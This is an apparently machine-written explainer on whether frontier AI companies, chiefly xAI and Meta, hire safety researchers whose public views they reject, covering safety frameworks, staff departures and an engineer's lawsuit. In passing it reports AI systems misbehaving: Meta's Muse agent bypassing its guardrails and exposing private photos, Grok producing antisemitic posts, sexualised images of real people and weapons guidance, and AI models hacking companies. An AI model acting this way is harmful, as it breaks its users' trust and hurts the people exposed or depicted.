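# Do AI companies hire safety researchers whose public views they reject?

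## What the question means and what would count as evidence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and all have recruited people to keep it from doing harm. Some of these people have said publicly that AI may kill everyone, that its development should slow down, or that their own employer behaves badly. A contrary public view is one that a person has stated publicly and that conflicts with the employer's stated position or conduct. Whether companies hire people with such views matters partly because outsiders cannot do all of the safety work. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024) that safety researchers inside a company may get stronger models, more computing power and more information than they would elsewhere.

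The five companies are frontier labs, meaning they train AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Nobody has settled exactly where the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what the models can do and sets no threshold for computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology does. California's legislators needed a line that a court could apply, so their September 2025 law, SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The looser definition suits a question about employers better, since a company may recruit for safety well before its next model crosses a legal threshold.

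### What safety staff do

Safety staff are employees whose main work is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's AI, whatever their team is called. Their jobs differ, and an opinion that causes no trouble in one can be awkward in another.

Some safety researchers do alignment research, which means trying to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" more broadly, for a system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or a whole society. 80,000 Hours groups alignment with neighbouring technical jobs such as interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) and threat modelling (working out how a system could cause harm).

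Other staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Most frontier labs now tie these tests to a safety framework, the company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies, including xAI and Meta. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI share a basic plan, which is to test during development and, if a dangerous ability turns up, add safeguards until the risk is "acceptable" before release. The company then reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model.

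Safeguards work is a separate kind of job. Engineers train models to refuse certain requests, build filters that catch harmful answers, and watch for misuse after release. Policy staff write the rules that everyone else applies, or represent the company to governments. Some of this work has little to do with human extinction. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's Model Policy team, led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness.

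It is not always clear who counts as a safety researcher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, is widely regarded as an alignment technique, but 80,000 Hours adds that it arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful. SB 53 has a narrower category, the "covered employee", who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Someone who tests models for biological risks easily fits that definition, but someone who works on how chatbots talk to lonely teenagers probably does not.

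### Two readings of "unacceptable"

People often ask whether an AI company would hire someone whose views it finds unacceptable. If "unacceptable" means a view that would stop the company from employing someone, the answer is no by definition, and there is nothing to investigate. If it means a view that the company's leaders publicly reject, the answer depends on whom companies have hired, and it may differ from one company to the next.

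Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the board of its nonprofit parent in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. It is not clear that his appointment counts as a company hiring a researcher whose views it rejects. He also wrote that many researchers and leaders at OpenAI had voiced related worries, so the leadership may not reject his view, and he took a board seat rather than a staff job.

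Whether a view counts as contrary also depends on the lab and the time. According to *All the labs AI safety plans*, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so an applicant to one of those labs who says the same is agreeing with its chief executive. Calling for a slowdown sets a person apart from the industry much less clearly than it used to, because the heads of frontier labs made such calls themselves in September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. (Dan Hendrycks has also advised xAI on safety.) Showing that a lab hired someone with a contrary view therefore requires comparing what the person had said with what that lab's leaders were saying at the time.

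### Four kinds of contrary view

Extreme risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Opinions about it are only one way to disagree with an AI company. Here are four, each with an invented applicant:

- Extreme risk is high. A statistician tells a podcast that she puts the chance of AI killing most people by 2050 at one in three.
- Development should slow or stop. An engineer signs an open letter that asks governments to forbid the training of larger models.
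- This company acts badly. A tester writes on social media that a lab, which she names, released a model before her team had finished testing it.
- Human replacement by AI would be welcome. A philosopher publishes an essay arguing that if machines come to have better lives than people, people should make way for them.

The statistician accuses nobody, and a lab might even count her forecast in her favour, since someone who takes a danger seriously will probably look harder for it. When Dylan Scandinaro became OpenAI's head of preparedness in February 2026, he wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Someone who wrote the same thing at a lab whose leaders dismiss such fears would be publicly contradicting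 them.

The engineer's letter conflicts with what a lab does every day, but it need not disqualify her. A person can want one rule for all companies and still work for one of them while no such rule exists, and a lab that fears its rivals might agree with her. The conflict would be much greater if she had demanded that this lab stop on its own.

The tester's employer worries less about her opinion than about what she will disclose next, whether or not she was right. A rival has much less reason to worry. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to new products. By January 2026 he held a senior role at Anthropic, where Vallone was to report to him, as The Decoder notes. His career is evidence against the claim that companies do not hire critics, but not against the narrower claim that they do not hire their own critics. People can also criticize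 a company's conduct without fearing human extinction. Researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as bias, have often regarded that fear as a distraction.

The philosopher may want less caution than the lab shows, whereas the other three want more. A manager could reasonably doubt that someone who would be content with a loss of human control will work hard to prevent it. The manager could also treat the essay as academic speculation with no bearing on the job, or privately agree with it.

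The researcher's job matters as well as her opinion. An interpretability researcher who favours a slowdown can do her daily work without the subject coming up, but a policy officer who favours one may have to argue the company's opposite position before a legislature.

### Posts, people, resources and decision rights

When a company says it has safety staff, it may mean any of four things, which can change independently. It may have safety posts on its organisation chart. It may have people in those posts. Those people may have resources: computing power, access to unreleased models, colleagues, and time before a launch. They may also have decision rights, the formal power to delay, change or stop the training or release of a model.

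OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, with base pay of up to $555,000 a year, and Altman announced in early February 2026 that Scandinaro would take the job, according to Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. Until then, the advertisement was evidence only that OpenAI wanted to fill the post. Five months later, the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving while OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The organisation chart alone does not show whether a change like that leaves the remaining researchers with less computing power, the same amount or more.

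Decision rights are the easiest of the four to overestimate. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal safety advisory group sends recommendations to the company's leadership. According to the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and which remaining risks to accept, and also decides what resources the safety work gets. That evaluation gave OpenAI 75% for having clear protocols for release decisions, which is fair, but a clear protocol can still leave safety staff without a veto. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian press report on Christiano's appointment, wrote instead that the board's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Both accounts can be true if the committee can overrule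 the chief executive, and in both, safety staff advise but don't make the final decision.

These distinctions also clarify what two common accusations mean. Deprioritising safety means giving it less weight than other aims. The evidence may be leaders' statements or cuts to staff, resources or authority, and an accuser should specify which. Safetywashing means presenting work or appointments as progress on safety when they do little to reduce risk. An example would be giving a well-known researcher a grand title but no computing power and no say over releases.

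### Why refusals stay out of sight

Companies announce at least their prominent hires but not their rejections, and rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. People who expect to be rejected may never apply.

Counting the critics a lab hires can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Forty researchers who have publicly criticised Lab A apply to it, and it hires four. Lab B has a reputation, deserved or not, for disliking critics, so only four apply, and it hires them all. Outsiders see four hires at each lab and conclude that the two are equally open. The acceptance rates, 10% at Lab A and 100% at Lab B, would make Lab B look more tolerant. Lab A's 10% also means little without a comparison to equally qualified applicants who have kept quiet. If Lab A hires 10% of them too, criticism made no difference to applicants' chances, but if it hires 40%, criticism lowered them considerably.

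Critics may also stay away by choice. 80,000 Hours warns that most jobs at frontier labs speed up the development of dangerous systems, and acknowledges that some people think it is never right to do such work while nobody has a plan to make it safe. A lab with no outspoken pessimists on its staff may have rejected them, frightened them off or failed to persuade them to join. Some may have joined and then changed their minds, since colleagues and high pay can shift opinions.

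Dismissals leave more evidence, but the employer can usually give another reason, such as a leak, poor performance or a reorganisation. SB 53 addresses this problem by requiring an employee who sues to show first that unlawful retaliation more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge considering a temporary order must also weigh the "chilling effect" on other staff.

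The new rules offer little protection for contrary public views. They cover an employee's warning only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, and if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. A podcast interview about extinction meets neither condition. The rules do not mention applicants, so a lab that rejects one for an opinion does not violate them.

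### What each kind of source can establish

An announcement shows who took which post and when. If that person had already stated a contrary view, one announcement refutes the claim that the company never hires such people, though no number of announcements can show that it never refuses them. An appointment also does not show that either side has adopted the other's opinion. Christiano wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that they can verify. A company's claims about how it handles catastrophic risk are somewhat stronger evidence than ordinary publicity, because SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer makes a materially false statement on the subject, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

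In a lawsuit, the complaint contains one side's allegations and the answer contains the other's. Contracts and emails attached to either can be strong evidence regardless of who wins. The court's findings of fact come only with a judgment, and many employment disputes settle without one.

A resignation letter is weak evidence about hiring, though it is good evidence of the reason a person gives for leaving and first-hand testimony about what they saw. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". His resignation bears on whether Anthropic hires people with contrary views only if he had published his before he joined. The absence of a critical letter is even weaker evidence, because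 departing employees may have agreed not to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get them to sign non-disparagement clauses, which forbid such criticism, and 80,000 Hours notes that these employees could not acknowledge that the agreements existed.

Anonymous reports are often the only way a refusal could become public, since the recruiter who knows the reason wants to keep her job. They are also the hardest to check, because the reader cannot judge what the source could have known or whether the source has a grudge. An unnamed employee's claim that a lab turned down a candidate for his opinions is a lead for reporters to follow. The claim becomes much stronger if a second person confirms it independently, or if the reporter has seen the message in which the recruiter gave the reason.

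## xAI: hiring safety staff while rejecting safety departments

Elon Musk had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014. In July 2023 he launched xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI, a company he had helped found. xAI recruited a prominent pessimist about AI almost immediately and later built a small safety team. By February 2026 the people who led that team had left, and Musk was calling safety departments fake.

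### An adviser who had warned about the company

In spring 2023 Dan Hendrycks was running the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit he had founded after his doctorate at Berkeley. In May the center published the statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the heads of several frontier labs signed. At about the same time, the center discussed reports that Musk would found an AI organisation in its newsletter, which Hendrycks edits. It wrote that another developer would probably increase competition and so leave less time and attention for making AI systems safe.

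According to TIME, Hendrycks then contacted xAI first, emailing Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee, to ask how the company intended to handle safety. That exchange led to his recruitment. He met Musk only late in the interviews and raised the problem of competitive pressure with him. Hendrycks says Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race".

After joining, he still said, "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor." He expected Musk's wealth to make xAI a leading company whether or not he joined, and he preferred to be the one advising it on safety. He kept his job at the nonprofit, accepted a salary of $1 a year and took no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. He also predicted that an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that killed all or most of humanity.

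xAI took him on despite his objection to founding another AI company. His fear of extinction did not conflict with views at xAI, since Musk had helped persuade AI leaders to sign the center's statement, as VentureBeat reported in 2023. His appointment is good evidence that labs sometimes recruit people who have criticised their conduct. It is weaker evidence about ordinary hiring, because a part-time adviser on $1 a year can leave whenever he likes, and the terms he described included no say over releases.

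In November 2024 Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train models, according to Goldman's *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (2024). It is unclear whether he still advises xAI. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a page on a Singapore government conference site, still listed him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025, on the same terms. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), a Center for AI Safety press release from June 2026, calls him the center's executive director and mentions no role at xAI. He may have stopped advising the company, but the press release is weak evidence of that because it is about somebody else's appointment.

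### The safety team and the missing Grok 4 report

Norman Mu led xAI's safety work on reasoning and on post-training, the stage after a model's main training when developers shape how it answers. Vincent Stark was head of product safety, and Alex Chen led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. In a farewell post on X, Mu said his team had produced the company's first official risk management framework (xAI's name for its safety framework), its first model cards and several rounds of safety training.

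xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a public model card. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had published no safety tests for Grok 4 or earlier versions. xAI did not answer when she asked whether a system card existed. The model cards Mu mentioned must therefore have come later.

xAI had not joined the voluntary commitments of July 2023, in which several American labs promised the White House to publish such reports. In May 2024, however, it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to disclose what their models can do and to be open about how they assess risks. The silence over Grok 4 is hard to square with that promise.

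Hendrycks publicly denied that xAI had skipped testing, writing that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. He was well placed to know whether the tests took place, but nobody outside xAI could judge their quality. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a system card "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but a system card is meant to answer those questions. OpenAI and Google had also drawn criticism, for publishing their system cards after releasing the models.

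Outsiders had particular reason to ask that week. On 8 July an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". After Grok 4 was released, Marks and others pointed out that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. A test of weapons knowledge would not have caught either problem. xAI apologised for the antisemitic posts, changed Grok 4's instructions and published the changes.

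### The departures, and Musk's answer

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. On 9 and 10 February, co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced that they were leaving, bringing the departures to six of the original twelve. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks, and describes Ba as having led research and safety at the company. Mu, Stark and Chen had also left. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring that would "improve speed of execution", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

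In The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, two unnamed former employees gave another explanation. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The other said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. Tangermann, in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*, reports another complaint, that xAI only ever copied what OpenAI had done a year earlier.

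People who leave a company frustrated may exaggerate. "Zero safety whatsoever" cannot be literally true, because xAI had published a safety framework and, after an international outcry over sexualised images, said it had changed Grok to block them. "Dead org" is a narrower claim about a team, and it fits the departure of three people who had led safety work.

Musk did not dispute that the team was gone. He replied on X that "everyone's job is safety" and that xAI's approach was "not some fake department with no power" that exists to calm outsiders. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, took this as a sign that safety at xAI was in a bad state. He also concluded from the interview that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as conscious, intelligent AIs do. That is a critic's reading, but if it is right, a researcher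 who shared Musk's stated fears in 2023 could have disagreed with him by 2026 without changing her mind.

Musk's argument is partly sound. A safety department that cannot delay a release may do little except reassure the public, which would make it safetywashing. Engineers may also take less care if they assume another team will catch their mistakes. Musk has also had his own theory of safe AI since at least 2023, when he said the safest kind would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Someone who believes that could sincerely see many trained refusals as damage to the model.

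But a company can give a powerless safety department more power, and Musk did not explain why he preferred to have no department. Some safety work needs specialists with time set aside for it. For example, testing whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen takes people who know biology. If everyone at the company is responsible for that test, it can easily be left undone, because programmers with product deadlines are unlikely to do it on the side.

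### Does the comparison with Tesla and SpaceX hold?

Musk supported his argument by pointing to his other companies. "Tesla has no safety team and is the safest car," he wrote, and he said much the same of SpaceX. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, reported a milder claim, that neither company has a massive, independent safety department. That is easier to defend, but it would not justify having no safety team at all.

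Tesla and SpaceX both answer to outside regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees Tesla and has investigated deadly crashes involving its cars. Musk has accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls, and in February 2025 his federal cost-cutting team cut some of the agency's jobs, as Fortune (2025) reported. SpaceX needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration for its commercial launches. No federal agency licenses AI models before release in the same way, so an AI company without a safety department may have nobody checking its model until the public uses it. A carmaker without one would still have an outside agency checking its cars.

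SpaceX also employs people to find faults. A Russian press report, *SpaceX уже доверила Grok контроль качества деталей* (2026), quotes a company vice-president who described an inspector checking the inside of a pipe with an endoscope for stray objects that could damage an engine. He said that people are about 94% accurate at this and that Grok, given the same video, reaches 99.9%. These are the company's own figures for its own product. He added that every employee had begun to use the system daily, which lends some support to Musk's idea of shared responsibility, but the inspector's job still exists alongside the jobs of the people who build the rocket.

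In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX, including amputations and one death, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it provides extensive safety training, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The injuries make SpaceX an awkward example of a place where everyone looks after safety, though they do not refute what Musk said about the rockets, since a company can build reliable rockets in a dangerous workshop.

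The products also differ. Engineers trying to make a rocket fly are already working on much of its safety, because an explosion is also a performance failure. But a clear and correct answer about growing anthrax is good performance for a chatbot, so an engineer who only wants Grok to be more capable has no reason to look for that answer, let alone prevent it. Rocket engineers can also learn from a failed test flight and build another rocket, but nobody could count on a second attempt after permanently losing control of an AI system.

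### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for pressing the company on safety. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, presents only his side.

Kim says that before he accepted the job, he asked to speak to Hendrycks and to Guodong Zhang, a co-founder. He told them about his interest in safety, described the risks he saw in rapidly advancing AI and asked how xAI planned to deal with them. He joined in April 2024, when the company had about thirty employees. If this is accurate, xAI hired him knowing that he worried about its technology. But he had voiced this worry in private, and Musk had expressed the same worry for years, so the hiring is weak evidence about whether xAI hires people whose public views it rejects.

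Nor did xAI hire him as safety staff. Kim built the software that the company used to collect training data and evaluate its models. In December 2024 it promoted him to lead research tools, reporting to Ba, and he moved to the safety team full-time only in July 2025. By his account he raised safety problems throughout:

- In December 2024, after xAI released an image generator for Grok, he told Hendrycks and Ba that safety had too few resources and too little support.
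- In January 2025 he warned Hendrycks that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons, and he raised similar concerns with Ba.
- In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests for biological risk, and training that would make Grok refuse dangerous questions, to Keiran Paster, who led a research team.
- In August 2025 he sent the legal department a report on discrimination by the model. He had found that Grok treated some racial groups worse than others. Ba received a copy.
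- On 12 September 2025 he briefed Musk on the project.

Kim and Hendrycks planned to present the work to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September. Kim alleges that on the evening of the 15th, Ba took him to an interview room and told him the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for firing him. Ba made Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left the room. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no answer. Most of the safety team left xAI afterwards, according to the complaint.

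Fortune described Ba as xAI's head of research and safety, but Kim says that Ba called AI safety "useless". Kim also says that in the autumn of 2024 Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and wanted to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as fast as possible. If Ba said so, he and Hendrycks agreed that AI could well kill everyone but drew opposite conclusions about whether to be more cautious.

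Kim makes five legal claims. Two are for retaliation under California's labour code, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law. The other three are for wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. In support of the last claim, he alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop him from receiving shares he would otherwise have earned. He asks for damages and a jury trial.

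Kim's account is detailed and dated, and it names a witness, Hendrycks, who could confirm or deny much of it under oath. The timing also supports Kim, since Ba fired him three days after Kim briefed Musk. But Hendrycks is not a neutral witness, because his nonprofit announced Kim's appointment as its president on 2 June, one week before Kim sued. Kim also filed the suit three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would hurt most. Neither fact makes the account false. A larger gap is that Kim's lawyers say Ba made and withdrew "a series of false accusations" at the last meeting, but don't specify them. A jury would want to know what they were before deciding whether xAI had a legitimate reason to dismiss him.

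xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit. Nobody had tested Kim's claims in court when eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* appeared that month, and the press had reported no ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

The former employees who spoke to The Verge blamed Musk, while Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him. For example, Kim alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that European rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. Both accounts may be partly right, since Musk could insist on legally required tests while wanting Grok to refuse less. But if Ba had been the only obstacle, his departure should have made room for a new safety team. Instead, Musk defended not having one in the same week that Ba left.

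### Who does the safety work now

In March 2026 Musk said that xAI "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up. Only two of its co-founders remained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*). More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok have left since SpaceX bought the company, according to Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. The company has also changed its name. The press often calls it SpaceXAI, but its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October, uses the name SpaceXSI.

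Someone still works on Grok's safety. SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 in September, and *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) lists safety upgrades among its main changes. In November the company said that automated filters screen users' requests and check the results, and that it continually tests these protections. Engineers have to build and maintain such filters. It is unclear who leads those engineers, or whether anyone still tests Grok for the dangers that worried Hendrycks and Kim.

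Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its affiliates on 23 November 2026 over sexualised images that Grok made of real people, including children. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* reports their allegation that the team responsible for testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three members. This is the most specific figure for the team's size, but it comes from the company's opponents. Virginia investigated before it sued, which makes the figure more credible than a rumour. The figure also agrees with what Kim and The Verge's sources said about the team's decline, but these accounts may not be independent, since the states' lawyers may have relied on press reports or spoken to the same former employees.

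The lawsuits also indicate the work such a team would have faced. Virginia cites an estimate that Grok generated and posted about three million sexualised images on X in the eleven days from 29 December 2025, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. Oregon alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearinghouse, and that investigators could at first act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked basic information. The company says it has zero tolerance for child exploitation and has strengthened Grok's protections.

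The problem of missing reports has also returned. When the company released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project argued that it may have broken California law by publishing no transparency report alongside the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The accusation comes from campaigners rather than a regulator. The departure of the people who wrote the first model cards could explain such an omission, but xAI had released Grok 4 without a card a year earlier, before they left. The cause may instead be the managers who decide what to publish. That month, SpaceXAI was also fighting a California law in court with arguments that could threaten AI transparency laws more widely, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

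New Mexico also sued at the start of December, this time naming Musk personally as well as his companies. The state alleges that the company ignored staff warnings about Grok, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If the state can prove that, the company had employees who saw the danger but had no power to stop it.

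## Meta: recruiting for safety under leaders who doubt extreme risks

Unlike Musk, Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, never campaigned against the danger of human extinction from AI, and for years his best-known scientist ridiculed the idea. Meta nevertheless hired a team of AI security researchers in June 2026, one of whom had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. It let the team go a little over three months later.

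### The sceptic who has left

Yann LeCun set up Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and later became the company's chief AI scientist. In June 2023 the BBC quoted him calling the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argued that language models are less intelligent than a cat because they remember little, cannot plan and do not understand the physical world. He also thought that an intelligent machine would have no urge to dominate people unless somebody built that urge into it.

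LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start his own company. His opinions are therefore poor evidence about whom Meta was willing to hire in 2026, and Zuckerberg's matter more.

### What Zuckerberg accepts and what he rejects

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning superintelligence that works for individual users. In it he acknowledged that safety would be critical and suggested that Meta would think carefully about what to make open source, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*.

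A year later, he complained that his rivals talked too much about danger. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, he was surprised that the discourse among AI developers was "so filled with doom". He had just criticised OpenAI and Anthropic in similar words in two newspaper interviews, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*.

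Yet the essay has a section on existential risk, where Zuckerberg addresses the concern that AI could gain enough control to put humanity "in peril". He disagrees with other labs mainly about the remedy. He says they hope to align one powerful system with good values, a view of alignment he calls "fundamentally flawed" because people want incompatible things and no single system could serve them all. He would give billions of people their own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks to further their user's goals, and let the agents check one another as competing businesses do. He considers it more dangerous for a lab to keep its strongest model to itself, even for safety reasons, because no other system could then check it.

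Zuckerberg raises a serious objection to this himself. An AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power. If it ran on 5% of the world's computing power and everyone else's agents shared the other 95%, its effective strength would be 500 against their 95. He answers that labs should commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals. But with a hundredfold advantage, the system would outweigh everyone else with any share above about 1%, so his balance would survive only if other labs copied the improvement quickly. Zuckerberg expects innovations to spread within months, but nobody knows whether that is fast enough, because it depends on how quickly the system improves.

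So a researcher can warn about losing control of AI without contradicting Zuckerberg, but she does contradict him if she wants governments or the industry to slow down. He wrote in August that any policy delaying American releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership. On 15 September, after the heads of other frontier labs had called for a slower pace, he argued on X that safer systems did not require an industry-wide slowdown. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* summarises the post as saying that a lab that thinks its model unsafe should hold it back without waiting for competitors to agree. He also reportedly helped to block a plan for an industry self-regulatory body by telling President Trump that he opposed it (*AI 안전 강화한다더니…메타, 영입 3개월 만에 전문가들 해고*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS).

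His advice to act alone is in tension with the August essay, where he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If he is right about the lead, a lab that pauses by itself puts itself at a serious disadvantage, and this is the competitive pressure that worried Hendrycks when he joined xAI.

### The product Meta held back

Zuckerberg offered Meta's delay of Muse as proof that a lab can restrain itself. The delayed Muse was a consumer product, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and sell a car for its user. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes it as an advanced AI model, which wrongly suggests that Meta held back a new system because of what it might be able to do. Meta also uses the name Muse for its models, such as Muse Spark, which may explain the confusion.

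Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Paul, a Reuters reporter, that the company had put off the release of its agent, Muse, in April 2026 to make it more secure. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September, after deciding that it met "the minimum bar". One safeguard is a separate program called Sentinel. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The designers also had to keep Sentinel from asking too often, because people who must approve every small step start approving without looking.

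The safeguards were still failing in the week of the launch. In internal posts that Paul saw, one employee described asking an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. The agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Meta did not respond to Paul's questions about the incidents in those posts.

A delay of about five months is long enough to be good evidence that Meta will hold up a product over security, but it is little evidence of how Meta would treat a warning about extreme risk. An agent that leaks family photographs drives customers away, so the delay served Meta's commercial interest as well as safety. Zuckerberg wrote in August that people will not adopt agents they do not trust. That commercial interest also explains why a company whose chief executive dislikes talk of doom would pay for alignment research.

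It is also unclear who ordered the delay, or whether safety staff could have insisted on it. In the August essay, Zuckerberg promised to give Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) also reported this promise. The power would belong to directors rather than safety staff, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta's shareholder meetings, so he can replace directors who use it in ways he dislikes.

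One of his critics, Anthony Aguirre, pointed to a different kind of incident, in which AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something more powerful, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Wang's warning about superintelligence

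Before Alexandr Wang joined Meta to run Meta Superintelligence Labs, he had published a much darker view of AI than Zuckerberg's. In March 2025, while he was chief executive of Scale AI, he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks, then an adviser to Scale, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They argued that if a country came close to sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would feel so threatened that they would probably sabotage its AI projects before it succeeded. They thought the threat of sabotage could deter a reckless race, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters war. They also wanted governments to keep advanced chips and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile states.

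That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and put Wang in charge of its AI work. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama, Meta's previous family of models, and valued Wang's ability to recruit a small, exceptional team, although Wang had never led the training of a frontier model. Wang still led the lab in October 2026.

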